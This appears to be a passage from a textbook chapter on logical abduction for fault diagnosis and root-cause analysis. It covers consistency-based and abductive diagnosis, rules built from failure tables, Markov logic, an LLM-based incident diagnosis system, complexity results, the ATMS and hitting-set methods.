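Root-cause analysis is the search for the fault behind a set of symptoms, such as a website that has stopped responding. To treat it as abduction, we put the possible faults in the hypothesis set, write rules for what each fault causes, and take the symptoms as the query. The car engine was a small example of this. In larger systems one fault often causes another, and the definition of an explanation doesn't specify which of them is the root.

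Henry, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomWise*, give the example of a memory leak, a programming error that makes software hold on to memory it no longer needs. The leak destabilises one service, and the services that depend on it then fail as well. A chain of this kind needs only two rules:

$$\text{memory leak} \rightarrow \text{service restart} \qquad\quad \text{service restart} \rightarrow \text{timeouts}$$

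Suppose users report timeouts, and the knowledge base entails that a memory leak causes a service restart, which causes timeouts. If the hypothesis set contains only "service restart", the search stops at the restart. If it contains only "memory leak", the search goes one step further back, to the leak. If it contains both, each is an explanation on its own, and both are subset-minimal. Semantic minimality selects the restart, because the leak entails the restart but the restart doesn't entail the leak. In a chain like this, the weakest explanation is the one closest to the symptoms, so semantic minimality doesn't select the root cause.

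One remedy is to allow only hypotheses that are not the conclusion of any rule. This excludes "service restart" and keeps "memory leak". But if somebody adds the rule that a faulty release causes the leak, the leak is excluded too and the release becomes the root. A skipped review may have caused the faulty release, and a deadline may have caused the skipped review. There is no logical point at which to stop, so a "root cause" is only the earliest cause that can be reached with the given rules and hypothesis set.

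In practice, people stop tracing causes when they reach one they can act on. An engineer on night duty can restart a service or redirect its traffic, while a developer can repair the leak, so the two need different lists of possible causes. Henry and colleagues deliberately restrict the search to a finite list of initiating causes informed by experts. They also note that the result affects accountability and later redesign, which gives people an interest in where the list ends. If it ends at "operator error", the search cannot return the confusing control panel that led to the error.

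### Diagnosis without a list of faults

For many machines, engineers know how the parts work but not all the ways they fail. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, defined diagnosis for this situation. The knowledge base $K$ describes how each component behaves if it is not faulty. When an observation $q$ contradicts the assumption that every component works, we withdraw the assumption for as few components as possible.

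For a set of components $\Delta$, let $A_\Delta$ be the assumption that everything in $\Delta$ is faulty and everything else works. The two definitions are then:

- *Consistency-based diagnosis* (Reiter's): a subset-minimal $\Delta$ such that $K \cup A_\Delta \cup \{q\}$ is consistent.
- *Abductive diagnosis*: a subset-minimal abductive explanation $S$ of $q$, so that $K \cup S \models q$.

Poole compares them in *Normality and Faults in Logic-Based Diagnosis* using two batteries in series, whose voltages add up. A working battery has between 1.2 and 1.6 volts, so two working batteries have between 2.4 and 3.2 volts in total. Suppose the meter shows 1.456 volts.

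The batteries cannot both work. If battery 1 is faulty and battery 2 works, there is no contradiction, because $K$ contains nothing about the voltage of a faulty battery. The same is true if battery 2 is faulty and battery 1 works. Under Reiter's definition, there are therefore two diagnoses, "battery 1" and "battery 2". It is also consistent for both to be faulty, but that diagnosis is not minimal.

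Abductive diagnosis needs rules about faults. In Poole's rules, a flat battery has between 0.3 and 1.2 volts and a shorted one has zero. Either battery may be shorted while the other works at 1.456 volts, or both may be flat, for example at 0.7 and 0.756 volts. One flat and one working battery can be ruled out because together they would give more than 1.5 volts. This diagnosis is more informative than Reiter's because it includes the kind of fault. It also keeps the case of two flat batteries, which Reiter's minimality requirement excludes. Poole points out that this depends partly on what we minimise, since abduction would also exclude that case if we preferred explanations with fewer faults.

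### Compatible with the symptoms, or enough to produce them

Reiter's condition is equivalent to credulous entailment because, in ordinary logic, $K \cup A_\Delta \cup \{q\}$ is consistent exactly when $q$ is true in at least one model of $K \cup A_\Delta$. The faults only have to be compatible with the symptoms. We saw earlier that under the credulous reading, the empty hypothesis explains every query that has an explanation. Reiter's definition avoids this because an empty $\Delta$ still adds the assumption that every component works, which the symptoms contradict.

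Whether they do contradict it depends on how we write the rules. Take the car engine, with each of the four faults absent unless $\Delta$ contains it. The driver complains of high fuel consumption and overheating, and the theory allows both in an engine with no listed fault. Reiter's definition therefore returns the empty diagnosis, as if the car were fine. To get a useful answer, we have to add rules that run from symptom to fault:

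$$\text{high fuel consumption} \rightarrow \text{rich mixture}$$

$$\text{overheating} \rightarrow (\text{lean mixture} \vee \text{low oil} \vee \text{low water})$$

Now the diagnoses are "rich mixture and low oil" and "rich mixture and low water", the same two pairs that abduction found with the original rules. Reiter proved that this kind of match holds in general for tables that link disorders to symptoms. The drawback is that the reversed rules add the assumption that the list of causes is complete.

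How much the two definitions differ depends on how precise the predictions are. Theseider Dupré, in *Abductive and Consistency-Based Diagnosis Revisited*, describes a prediction as a set of possible values. If two batteries are flat, for instance, the predicted total is between 0.6 and 2.4 volts. A prediction is consistent with a reading if the set contains it, and implies the reading only if the set contains nothing else. So "both batteries are flat" is consistent with 1.456 volts but doesn't imply it, which is why Poole includes the exact voltages in his hypotheses. If every combination of faults predicts one exact value for everything we can observe, the two definitions give the same diagnoses. An example of a fault with an exact prediction is a logic gate stuck at 0.

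When a model's predictions are vague, checking that a fault is compatible with the observations can be useless. In an example from Theseider Dupré, a weak pump reduces the flow into a tank, and a control system responds by reducing the flow out. A model that records only whether each flow is above or below normal cannot predict how the level will change next, so the pump fault is consistent with any trend but implies none. Theseider Dupré solves this by adding an assumption about which flow has fallen more. If the outflow has fallen more, the level recovers, and the explanation is that the control system is compensating for the pump.

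Because of the same weakness, a component can count as faulty under Reiter's definition even when no known fault produces the observed behaviour. If the meter on the two batteries shows five volts, each battery on its own is still a diagnosis, although the faulty one would have to supply at least 3.4 volts. Struss and Dressler (1989), in *"Physical Negation" Integrating Fault Models into the General Diagnostic Engine*, raised this objection against an influential diagnosis program of the time, which lacked knowledge of how components behave when faulty. Their extended version also checks whether a fault would explain the observations. If the only known faults are flat and shorted batteries, abductive diagnosis finds no explanation for five volts, which might lead somebody to check the meter.

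Poole found that fault knowledge is easier to extend in the abductive form. Suppose somebody may have fitted small batteries of 0.5 to 0.8 volts by mistake. For abduction, we add one hypothesis and one rule. For consistency-based diagnosis with reversed rules, we have to find and rewrite every rule under which a voltage in that range implies "flat", because those rules are now false. Poole concluded that neither definition of diagnosis is the only correct one and that each needs its own kind of knowledge base. Where engineers know the design but few of the faults, Reiter's consistency-based definition seems the better choice, since abduction would have few fault rules to use.

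### Turning failure tables into rules

Somebody has to write the rules about faults, and this effort has kept many companies from using such methods. Koitz and Wotawa, in *From Theory to Practice*, proposed in 2015 to take the rules from documents that engineers already produce. A failure mode and effects analysis is a table that lists, for each component, how it can fail and what the failure does to the system. Some industries require one. Five rows from the table for a wind turbine's converter, the part that connects a turbine of variable speed to a grid of constant frequency, look roughly like this:

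| Component | Fault | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Fan pin | corrosion | cabinet temperature, turbine power |
| Fan bearing | thermo-mechanical fatigue | cabinet temperature, turbine power |
| Capacitor | electrochemical ageing | power-cabinet temperature, turbine power, higher resistance |
| Capacitor | electrochemical ageing | power-cabinet temperature, turbine power, lower resistance, over-voltage alarm, traces of electrolyte |
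| Transistor wire bonding | high-cycle fatigue | inverter-cabinet temperature, nacelle temperature, turbine power |

"Turbine power" means that the output differs from the expected one, and the temperatures are higher than predicted. A program turns each component-fault pair into a hypothesis and writes one Horn rule for each effect, such as "if the fan pin is corroded, the cabinet is too hot". It also adds rules that forbid opposite effects, such as a resistance that is both higher and lower. The table has to use the same wording for an effect each time, because two descriptions of one effect would become two unrelated atoms.

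The conversion can easily go wrong, as the two capacitor rows show. They have the same component and the same fault, so the method, applied literally, turns them into a single hypothesis. That hypothesis is inconsistent because it entails both a higher and a lower resistance, which the added rule forbids. As a result, an ageing capacitor could never explain anything. To fix this, someone has to notice the problem and give the two rows different fault names.

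The fan rows list the same effects, so no observation in the table can distinguish a corroded pin from a worn bearing. Koitz and Wotawa merge such faults into one hypothesis, reasoning that a technician who cannot distinguish them would have to repair or replace both anyway. Identical effects can also be a sign that the analysis left out a useful measurement.

If several explanations remain, the program suggests what to measure next. For a possible observation $o$, let $p$ be the share of the remaining explanations that entail it. The best choice is the observation with the highest entropy:

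$$H(o) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

Suppose we know only that the turbine's power is off. If we merge the fan faults and keep the capacitor rows separate, there are four explanations. Two of them entail a hot power cabinet, so $p = 0.5$ and the entropy is 1. One entails a hot nacelle (the housing on top of the tower), which gives an entropy of 0.81. The technician should check the power cabinet first, because either result eliminates half of the explanations.

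Koitz and Wotawa converted 12 failure tables, which covered wind-turbine parts, circuit boards, a Ford connector system and instruments on two space telescopes, among others. Only the table for a transformer already distinguished all its faults. These are four of the 12, before and after merging:

| Failure table | Faults before | Faults after | Average explanations before | Average explanations after |
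|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical circuits | 32 | 15 | 191.6 | 1.0 |
| Turbine inverter | 29 | 23 | 33.0 | 6.0 |
| Turbine backup components | 25 | 19 | 25.1 | 3.5 |
| Turbine transformer | 4 | 4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Merging greatly reduces the number of explanations, though part of the reduction comes only from counting several faults as one, since a technician who receives a merged fault still has several parts to deal with. The program also answered in well under half a second on average. However, Koitz and Wotawa generated the symptoms at random rather than taking them from a broken machine, so the tests could not measure how often the method finds the right fault.

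### Weights on an IT network

In computer networks, most of the relevant knowledge is about which components depend on which others. *Using Abduction in Markov Logic Networks for Root Cause Analysis* (Schoenfisch, von Stülpnagel and colleagues, 2015) combines a graph of these dependencies with estimates of how likely each risk is. The risks come from a catalogue that the German Federal Office for Information Security maintains. A component fails if one of its risks occurs, or if a component it depends on fails and no redundant component can take over.

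Markov logic attaches weights to formulas. Hard formulas, such as the dependencies, must hold in every possible world. Soft formulas have a number $w_i$, and the probability of a world $x$ is

$$P(x) = \frac{1}{Z} \exp\Big(\sum_i w_i\, n_i(x)\Big)$$

where $n_i(x)$ is the number of cases in which formula $i$ is true in $x$, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For example, "malicious software affects the mail server" has weight −1.2. A world in which this happens is $e^{-1.2} \approx 0.30$ times as probable as an otherwise identical world in which it doesn't. A negative weight thus works like a penalty on the hypothesis.

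Without further rules, the most probable world would contain the failure but no cause, because every risk lowers the sum of the weights. Schoenfisch and colleagues therefore add reversed rules, much like those for the car engine. If a component is unavailable, these rules require that something it depends on is unavailable or that one of its risks has occurred. The solver must then include at least one cause, and because all causes have negative weights, it includes no more than are needed to explain the failure. The reversed rules again assume that the list of risks is complete.

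Schoenfisch and colleagues tried the method on two incidents from their own research group. In one, the office printer no longer scanned documents to e-mail, though it still printed and copied. After discussions with two experts, the administrator found that the printer's account on the login server was suspended. When the researchers told the program that printing and copying worked but scanning didn't, it returned "systematic trying-out of passwords" on the login server.

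The program correctly identified the server, but the researchers could not establish whether anyone had been guessing passwords. They had not listed a suspended account among the risks for the example, so the program could only return a similar risk. The administrator had also successfully sent a test e-mail from his own account. The mail service uses the same login server, so entering this observation would apparently have excluded the server as the cause, because the model treats a component as available to everyone or to no one, whereas the real fault affected one account.

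In the other incident, a server for program code was slow. From this observation alone, the program returned an overload of the server's virtual machine as the explanation. The user ruled that out and added that the group's website was failing too. The program then returned congestion on the network interface that the server and the website shared, which was correct. A colleague had released a data set of several gigabytes, and a few hundred simultaneous downloads had filled the connection. The program did not trace the congestion back to the release because the release was not among its hypotheses.

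Two incidents are thin evidence, especially since both were modelled in hindsight with the administrators who had solved them. The program also usually shows only the most probable cause. If two causes are equally probable, it picks one at random, so a user who is shown the wrong one has to reject it before seeing the other.

### Keeping the rivals on record

Bi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *JustDiag!*, address this last problem in a system built on large language models. Such models write fluent incident reports, but a report may not show which alternatives the model considered or what spoke against its conclusion. JustDiag stores these as separate records:

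- *Evidence* is an observation from the monitoring data, with its source.
- *Findings* are interpretations of the evidence.
- *Hypotheses* are the competing root causes.
- *Claims* are statements that should hold if a hypothesis is correct.
- *Assessments* are verdicts on the claims: supported, contradicted or insufficient evidence.

A coordinating program proposes hypotheses and sends them to specialised agents, such as those for storage or networks, which assess the claims. Each hypothesis's score is the weight of the supporting verdicts minus that of the contradicting ones. A verdict has more weight if the agent is confident or the claim has high priority. The system can end a case as resolved or provisionally resolved, ask for more evidence, or declare it stalled.

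Neither condition of our definition applies here. Language models give the verdicts, and no program checks that a hypothesis is consistent with a knowledge base or entails the symptoms. Bi and colleagues first framed the task as building a proof, but they dropped this approach because real incidents rarely have a single clear chain from cause to symptom.

JustDiag was tested on 66 incidents from a very large data centre. Engineers had written an account of each incident, which served as a reference and not as certain truth. The main baseline was the same system without the justification method, and the other baselines were two agent systems, RCAgent and Flow-of-Action. A second language model scored the final diagnosis (outcome) and how the system handled evidence, alternatives, contradictions and uncertainty (process).

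| | JustDiag | Without justification method | RCAgent | Flow-of-Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome score | 57.7 | 51.0 | 44.3 | 42.8 |
| Process score | 50.5 | 44.0 | 9.5 | 9.3 |
| Cases completed | 62 of 66 | 65 of 66 | – | – |
| Average time in seconds | 457 | 316 | 64 | 276 |

The outcome scores vary by about 20 points from case to case, so chance could account for part of the 6.7-point gain. The two outside systems were not designed to export such records, so their low process scores mean little. Bi and colleagues also removed parts of JustDiag one at a time on a subset of ten incidents. Removing the links from findings to evidence lowered the process score from 53.8 to 35.4, while removing competing hypotheses raised the outcome score slightly, from 53.6 to 55.8. Ten cases are too few to prove that competing hypotheses do harm, but the result gives no sign that they improve the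 answer.

In one case, a flood of connections had overwhelmed a machine and slowed its disks. The system without the justification method identified the disks as the root cause and closed the case. JustDiag favoured the flood as the cause, but it also recorded two alternatives, listed a check that was still missing and marked the case as stalled, so an engineer could have continued the investigation from there.

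In the other case, JustDiag concluded that heavy writing had saturated the disk, and it marked the cause as resolved. It recorded no important conflicts and had assessed every claim of the winning hypothesis. But according to the engineers' account, a burst of incoming traffic had exhausted the machine, and any swapping or logging to disk was probably secondary. The only alternatives JustDiag had proposed at the start were a processor problem and a memory problem, so its careful records of how the three hypotheses compared didn't reveal that traffic was missing.

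### Missing faults, missing rules and false causes

As in the printer example, a program gives no warning that a fault is missing from its hypotheses if another hypothesis covers the symptoms. Even "nothing is wrong" can be the missing hypothesis. Henry and colleagues tested the medical version of their system on 42 written cases from child neurology. The system ranked the diagnosis that specialists agreed on first in 30 cases and among the top five in 37. In at least one case, it classified a normal pattern as a disease because it focuses on diseases.

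As a precaution, Poole adds a catch-all hypothesis, the fault "broken", where no fault model exists, with a rule that a broken battery has some voltage outside the normal range. This hypothesis can explain almost any bad reading, so it should have a high penalty. When it is the preferred explanation, somebody should look for a fault not yet on the list.

A missing rule can lead abduction to report a fault that isn't there. Suppose the memory leak also slows the disk, but the knowledge base lists only a disk fault as a cause of a slow disk. For "timeouts and a slow disk", abduction returns the leak together with a disk fault, and a technician replaces a good disk. When no rule leads to a symptom, abduction finds no explanation, whereas consistency-based diagnosis ignores the symptom, as Poole notes, because it contradicts nothing.

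Failure tables usually cover one fault at a time, and the rules made from them add up the effects of multiple faults, but real faults can cancel each other out. In Poole's example, an overcharged battery and a flat one total 2.44 volts, which is a normal reading for two working batteries, so Reiter's definition returns the empty diagnosis. Abduction returns the pair of faults as well as "both work", but a preference for fewer faults then removes the pair.

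Measurements are also harder to interpret when there may be several faults. Reiter describes a circuit in which three multipliers feed two adders, and one of the two results is wrong. There are four diagnoses, two with one fault and two with two faults, and each predicts that the middle multiplier outputs either 4 or 6. A measurement of 5 would refute all four and introduce four new ones, each with three faults. If we knew there was only one fault, measurements could never add new diagnoses to the list.

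The hardest error to detect from inside the knowledge base is a rule that records a correlation. Suppose an alarm has always gone off shortly before the timeouts, and someone writes the rule "alarm → timeouts". If the alarm is in the hypothesis set, it meets the same two conditions for explaining the timeouts as the leak does, even though switching it off would not stop them. Engineers write failure tables with causes in mind, so rules from those tables are less prone to this error than JustDiag, whose agents work from monitoring data. In the case that JustDiag wrongly closed, part of the evidence for the disk hypothesis was that blocked processes and disk trouble occurred together, but this would also have happened if traffic had caused both.

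An intervention can distinguish the two. In the incident with the slow code server, the administrators moved the large download to another machine, and both the code server and the website recovered.

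## How hard is it to find an explanation, and how do programs do it?

The car engine has four possible faults, so we could test all 16 hypotheses by hand. This is not feasible for larger systems. For example, Koitz and Wotawa converted a failure table for electrical circuits that lists 32 faults, which gives $2^{32}$ hypotheses, more than four billion. Each additional fault doubles the number. Good programs avoid testing most hypotheses, but no known program is fast on every knowledge base.

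### Checking an explanation and finding one

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some program solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that such programs can solve. Deciding whether a set of Horn rules entails an atom is in P, because a program can apply the rules repeatedly until they produce no new atoms.

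A problem is in the larger class NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a formula has a model. Finding a model may take a long search, but checking one is quick. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and we can translate every other problem in NP into it in polynomial time. A fast program for one NP-complete problem would therefore give us a fast program for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a program or proved that none exists.

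If $K$ does not entail $q$, a single model of $K$ in which $q$ is false is a short proof of this. Problems whose "no" answers have short proofs form the class coNP. To test whether a hypothesis is an explanation, we must check both consistency and entailment. Eiter and Gottlob proved that this test is complete for DP, the class of problems that combine one NP question with one coNP question.

To find an explanation, we have to search for a hypothesis that passes the test, and the test is itself a search. The polynomial hierarchy classifies problems by how many searches they nest. It is defined using oracles. Angiulli, Ben-Eliyahu-Zohary and Palopoli (2003), in *Outlier Detection using Default Logic*, loosely describe an oracle as a subprogram whose running time isn't counted. The first level, $\Sigma_1$, is NP. The second, $\Sigma_2$, contains the problems that are in NP if we have an oracle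 for NP. The third uses an oracle for the second, and so on. Swapping the "yes" and "no" answers to the problems in $\Sigma_k$ gives the class $\Pi_k$, so $\Pi_1$ is coNP. Angiulli and colleagues describe a problem at level $k$ as having $k$ independent sources of complexity, each with exponentially many candidates.

The table shows the complexity classes of two problems about abduction in propositional logic. Each problem is complete for its class, so it is among the hardest in that class.

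| Knowledge base | Does the query have an explanation? | Is a given hypothesis in some subset-minimal explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| Horn rules | NP | NP |
| Any formulas | $\Sigma_2$ | $\Sigma_2$ |
| Default theory, credulous explanation | $\Sigma_2$ | $\Sigma_3$ |
| Default theory, skeptical explanation | $\Sigma_3$ | $\Sigma_4$ |

Eiter and Gottlob proved the results for ordinary logic, and Eiter and colleagues those for default theories.

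### Where the levels come from

For Horn rules, we can test both consistency and entailment quickly, so only the search for the hypothesis is left. It is hard because hypotheses can exclude each other. To see why, we can turn any satisfiability problem into the diagnosis of an imaginary machine:

1. For each variable $x$, the machine has two faults, "$x$ is true" and "$x$ is false", and a rule forbids having both.
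2. For each condition such as "$x$ or not $y$ or $z$", the machine has a symptom. Any of the faults "$x$ is true", "$y$ is false" and "$z$ is true" causes it.
3. The query is that all the symptoms occur.

Each explanation of the query corresponds to a choice of truth values that meets every condition. All the rules are Horn rules, so a fast program for abduction with Horn rules would also solve satisfiability quickly. The rich and lean mixtures in the car engine are a similar pair of faults, because they can't both be present, just as a variable can't be both true and false.

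If no rule forbids anything, no search is needed, because we can assume every hypothesis at once. If the query still doesn't follow, it has no explanation, and if it does, we remove superfluous hypotheses one by one. Zanuttini's *New Polynomial Classes for Logic-Based Abduction* collects seven cases from earlier work that have polynomial-time methods, including this one. In another, the input lists every model of the knowledge base. Abduction is fast there, but only because the input is already enormous. The paper adds several new cases, including knowledge bases made of parity conditions such as "an odd number of these switches are on".

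With arbitrary formulas, testing entailment is a second search. A program must find a hypothesis and check that no model of the knowledge base and the hypothesis makes the query false. There can be exponentially many hypotheses and exponentially many models.

Credulous explanation from a default theory is also at the second level, because we can search for the hypothesis and a suitable belief set together, and then need only a second search for the ordinary deduction that checks the set. Skeptical explanation takes three searches, because we have to choose a hypothesis, go through all the belief sets it produces, and deduce within each one.

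Requiring a minimal explanation adds little work in ordinary logic. We can check whether an explanation with $n$ members is minimal using $n$ entailment tests, each leaving out a different member. If the query doesn't follow in any of these tests, no smaller subset can entail it either, because adding formulas never removes a conclusion.

This shortcut fails with defaults. Suppose a hallway light has two switches and is on when both are up or both are down. We assume that a switch is down unless we have grounds to think it is up. The light is on, and the hypotheses are "switch 1 is up" and "switch 2 is up". Together they explain the light, but the pair isn't minimal, because the empty hypothesis also explains it: by default, both switches are down. Removing one hypothesis at a time doesn't reveal this, since the light should be off when only one switch is up. In general, we have to examine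 every subset, which adds a level in both default rows of the table.

Deciding whether a hypothesis is necessary does not involve this extra level. If an explanation lacks the hypothesis, so does any minimal explanation contained in it, which means we don't need to check which explanations are minimal.

These results apply to propositional default theories. Eiter and colleagues found that the complexity is exponentially higher for theories with variables and a fixed set of individuals. They also identified some classes of default theories for which abduction is tractable.

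### Removing the searches one at a time

Angiulli and colleagues show how restrictions on a default theory remove these searches. They look for outliers, facts that conflict with what we would expect from the rest of the knowledge base. Suppose birds normally fly, Tweety is a bird, and Tweety does not fly. If we delete "Tweety does not fly", the knowledge base skeptically entails that Tweety flies. If we also delete "Tweety is a bird", it no longer does. Angiulli and colleagues therefore call "Tweety is a bird" an outlier and "Tweety does not fly" its witness.

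Outlier detection is closely related to abduction. For defaults like "birds normally fly", where the conclusion is also the assumption that must be consistent, Angiulli and colleagues prove that a fact is an outlier exactly when it is a minimal skeptical explanation of the opposite of its witness. For example, if the witness is that Tweety does not fly, the outlier is that Tweety is a bird, which explains why Tweety should fly. In outlier detection, however, nobody supplies the query, so a program has to find the witness as well.

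| Default theory | Is there an outlier? | Searches left |
|---|---|---|
| Any formulas | $\Sigma_3$ | witness and outlier, belief sets, deduction |
| Only literals and conjunctions of literals | $\Sigma_2$ | witness and outlier, belief sets |
| Only defaults from at most one atom to one literal | NP | witness and outlier |
| The same, with no cycles among the defaults | P | none |

In the second row, deduction only requires looking up literals in a set. In the third, a program can test skeptical entailment in time proportional to the square of the theory's size. In the last, a minimal witness never contains more than one fact, so the program can try every candidate. Someone writing a knowledge base with abduction in mind could use the table as a guide to how much computation each kind of rule will require.

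### When statements can be partly true

In *Complexity of Abduction in Łukasiewicz Logic*, Inoue and Kozhemiachenko (2025) studied a logic in which truth comes in degrees from 0 to 1. In one of their examples, the set of allowed hypotheses determines how precise an explanation can be. A lift has a green light that is on when the load is at least a quarter of its capacity, and a blue light that is on when the load is at most two thirds. The observation to explain is that both lights are on. If hypotheses can compare the load with any number of twelfths, the weakest explanation is that the load is between 3/12 and 8/12 of capacity. If they can use only tenths, the weakest explanation is that it is between 3/10 and 6/10.

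Inoue and Kozhemiachenko proved that finding an explanation in a logic with infinitely many truth values is $\Sigma_2$-complete, as in ordinary logic. The problem is easier, NP-complete, for knowledge bases made only of simple "or" statements. In this logic, "low oil or low water" is fully true when the two degrees of truth add up to at least 1. A program can therefore set both to one half, whereas ordinary logic would require at least one to be true. The entailment test then becomes a system of linear inequalities, which the program can solve in polynomial time.

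The advantage disappears if the knowledge base can contain comparisons, such as "the load is at least one half". Because a comparison is either wholly true or false, comparisons can express any problem of ordinary logic, and abduction is again at the second level.

Less is known about semantic minimality, the preference for the weakest explanation. Inoue and Kozhemiachenko show that recognizing such an explanation is in $\Pi_2$ and that deciding whether a hypothesis is relevant to one is in $\Sigma_3$. They did not know whether the problems are that hard, and they said the exact levels were unknown for ordinary logic too.

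### What completeness does not tell us about running time

A completeness result compares problems with each other and gives no running time. To derive running times, researchers often used the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that satisfiability takes exponential time even when every condition has only three literals. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a computer-checked proof, which the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow discusses in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Any lower bound for abduction that assumed the hypothesis has therefore lost its support.

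The completeness results still stand, because they are proved by translations like the one from satisfiability to the imaginary machine. The refutation also doesn't make abduction tractable. The new algorithms take less than exponential time when every condition has three literals, but nobody has shown that polynomial time is enough.

### Starting with too much and shrinking it

Zanuttini gives a general method for ordinary logic, with a burglar as the example. The burglar wants a house whose residents are far away but have not moved out. He knows the following:

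- If the residents are asleep, the shutters are closed, it is night, the house is not empty and they are not far away.
- If the house is empty or the residents are far away, nobody answers the phone.
- If it is night, the house is not empty and the residents are not far away, they are asleep.
- If the shutters are closed, the residents are asleep or far away, or the house is empty.

The burglar can check the shutters, the time of day and the phone. No combination of these explains "not empty and far away", because whatever he observes, the residents may be at home or may have moved out. He therefore risks assuming that the house isn't empty, which gives him a fourth abducible.

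The method first considers only full hypotheses, which make every abducible either true or false. There are 16, of which ten are consistent with the knowledge base. Eight of those ten allow the query to be false, and the other two are explanations. In one, the shutters are closed in the daytime, nobody answers the phone and the house is not empty. In the other, the shutters are open at night and the rest is the same.

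Next, we remove every part of the explanation that isn't needed. In the daytime case, the phone is unnecessary. But without "daytime" the residents might be asleep, without "shutters closed" they might be at work, and without "not empty" they might have moved out. This leaves "the shutters are closed, it is daytime and the house is not empty".

A program can compute a formula that describes all the successful full hypotheses without listing them, using a form of the forgetting described earlier for ontologies. Zanuttini proves that the method runs in polynomial time whenever the form of the knowledge base and query makes forgetting and the entailment tests fast. The order in which the program tries to remove parts of a hypothesis may affect which minimal explanation it returns.

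### Prime implicates and the ATMS

A different approach, called consequence finding, negates the query, derives what follows from that negation and $K$, and then negates the result. It works because if $K$ and $S$ together entail $q$, then $K$ and "not $q$" together entail "not $S$". Koopmann and colleagues' program for ontologies uses this approach.

The most useful consequences are the prime implicates. An implicate is an "or" of literals that the knowledge base entails, and it is prime if no shorter part of it is entailed. For instance, the car-engine theory entails "not low oil, or overheating, or rich mixture", but that isn't prime, because "not low oil, or overheating" is also entailed. If a prime implicate contains the query, negating its other literals gives an explanation.

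Programs can find prime implicates by a technique called resolution. The three rules in Brachman and Levesque's lectures are "if p, q and r, then g", "if q but not p, then g" and "if r but not q, then g". When q and r are true, g follows from the first rule if p is true and from the second if p is false, so the two rules together give "if q and r, then g". Combining this with the third rule removes q in the same way and leaves "if r, then g". This is a prime implicate, and it yields "r" as an explanation for g.

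For Horn rules, the assumption-based truth maintenance system (ATMS), which the computer scientist Johan de Kleer introduced in 1986, keeps the explanations up to date as rules arrive. It attaches a label to each atom that lists the minimal sets of assumptions from which the atom follows. To handle the driver's two symptoms as one query, we add an atom "complaint" with the rule that high fuel consumption and overheating together lead to it. The program then works as follows:

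1. Each fault starts with a label that contains only itself.
2. The rule from "rich mixture" gives "high fuel consumption" the label {rich mixture}.
3. The other three fault rules give "overheating" the label {lean mixture}, {low oil}, {low water}.
4. The rule against having both mixtures records {rich mixture, lean mixture} as a contradiction.
5. For "complaint", the program combines each set for the first symptom with each set for the second. That gives three pairs, and it deletes the one that contains the contradiction.

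The label of "complaint" is now {rich mixture, low oil} and {rich mixture, low water}, the two subset-minimal explanations we found earlier. The program forms the third explanation, which contains all three faults, only if a rule requires it, because it discards any set that contains a smaller one.

Levesque proved that the ATMS computes the simplest explanations in his sense when an agent believes everything that follows from its knowledge base. This gave a widely used program a definition that doesn't depend on how it works.

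Labels can become very long. With 20 symptoms and two separate causes for each, the conjunction of the symptoms has $2^{20}$ minimal explanations, more than a million. The number of answers that programs like the ATMS return is only part of the reason abduction is slow. *Abductive and Default Reasoning* (Selman and Levesque, 1990) shows that finding even one explanation from a given set of assumptions is NP-hard for Horn rules, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP. It also identifies a subtask that accounts for the difficulty of finding both explanations and extensions of default theories.

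### Levesque's faster procedure

Levesque's limited notion of belief allows a faster search. The program looks at each stored rule that leads to the query and returns the rule's condition, without combining rules.

The wind turbine gearbox example in *Applying algorithm selection to abductive diagnostic reasoning* (Koitz-Hristov and Wotawa, 2018) shows the difference. A broken filter and overheated oil together lead to poor lubrication. Leaks and cracks in the cooler together overheat the oil. A damaged pump reduces oil pressure, which also leads to poor lubrication.

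For poor lubrication, the faster procedure returns the explanations "broken filter and overheated oil" and "reduced pressure". A full search with the four component faults as hypotheses returns "broken filter, cooler leaks and cooler cracks" and "damaged pump". To get from the first pair to the second, we run the procedure again on "overheated oil" and "reduced pressure".

Repeating the faster procedure can miss explanations that a full search would find. For the three rules about g, it returns each rule's conditions but misses "r", because no stored rule leads from r alone to g. The procedure may still suit an engineer who wants to work backwards one cause at a time and can stop at any point.

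### Conflicts and hitting sets

Satisfiability solvers have become very good at finding contradictions, and abduction can use this. We assume the theory, the negation of the query and every abducible. If the query has an explanation, these assumptions contradict each other, and we look for the smallest sets of abducibles that cause the contradiction. Koitz-Hristov and Wotawa call this approach proof-tree completion.

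For the car engine, we assume all four faults and "the engine doesn't have both symptoms". There are three minimal conflicts:

- rich mixture and lean mixture
- rich mixture and low oil
- rich mixture and low water

The first contradicts the theory without any help from the query, so we discard it. The other two are the explanations.

Many programs find these conflicts indirectly. They first compute the correction sets, which are the minimal sets of faults we could drop to remove every contradiction. Here, the correction sets are {rich mixture} and {lean mixture, low oil, low water}. A hitting set contains at least one member of each correction set, and the minimal hitting sets here are exactly the three conflicts above. This duality holds in general.

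If we want only the explanation with the lowest penalty, we can interleave the two steps. In the earlier example, the penalties were 3.3 for a rich mixture, 4.3 for low water and 5.6 for low oil. We'll also assume a penalty of 4.0 for a lean mixture.

1. The cheapest hypothesis is the empty one. A solver looks for a model in which the query is false, and finds an engine with every fault except a rich mixture. It overheats but doesn't use too much fuel. Any hypothesis that is true in this model fails, so an explanation must contain "rich mixture".
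2. The cheapest hypothesis is now "rich mixture" alone. The solver finds an engine with that single fault, which uses too much fuel but stays cool. An explanation must therefore also contain one of the other three faults.
3. The cheapest hypothesis is now "rich mixture and lean mixture", at 7.3. It contradicts the theory, so the program excludes it.
4. "Rich mixture and low water" comes next, at 7.6. It is consistent, and the solver finds no model in which the query is false.

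The program can stop, because it has already ruled out every lower-weight hypothesis. It never had to test low oil. According to Koitz-Hristov and Wotawa, Saikko and colleagues built a program of this type from an integer-programming solver and a satisfiability solver, and it outperformed a leading answer-set solver. Ignatiev and colleagues later improved the method.

### Explanations as answer sets

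We can also write the problem as a logic program whose answer sets are the explanations. For the car engine, the program has three parts. Choice rules let each fault be present or absent, which gives 16 candidates. The theory's fault rules then derive the symptoms. Finally, three constraints reject unwanted candidates:

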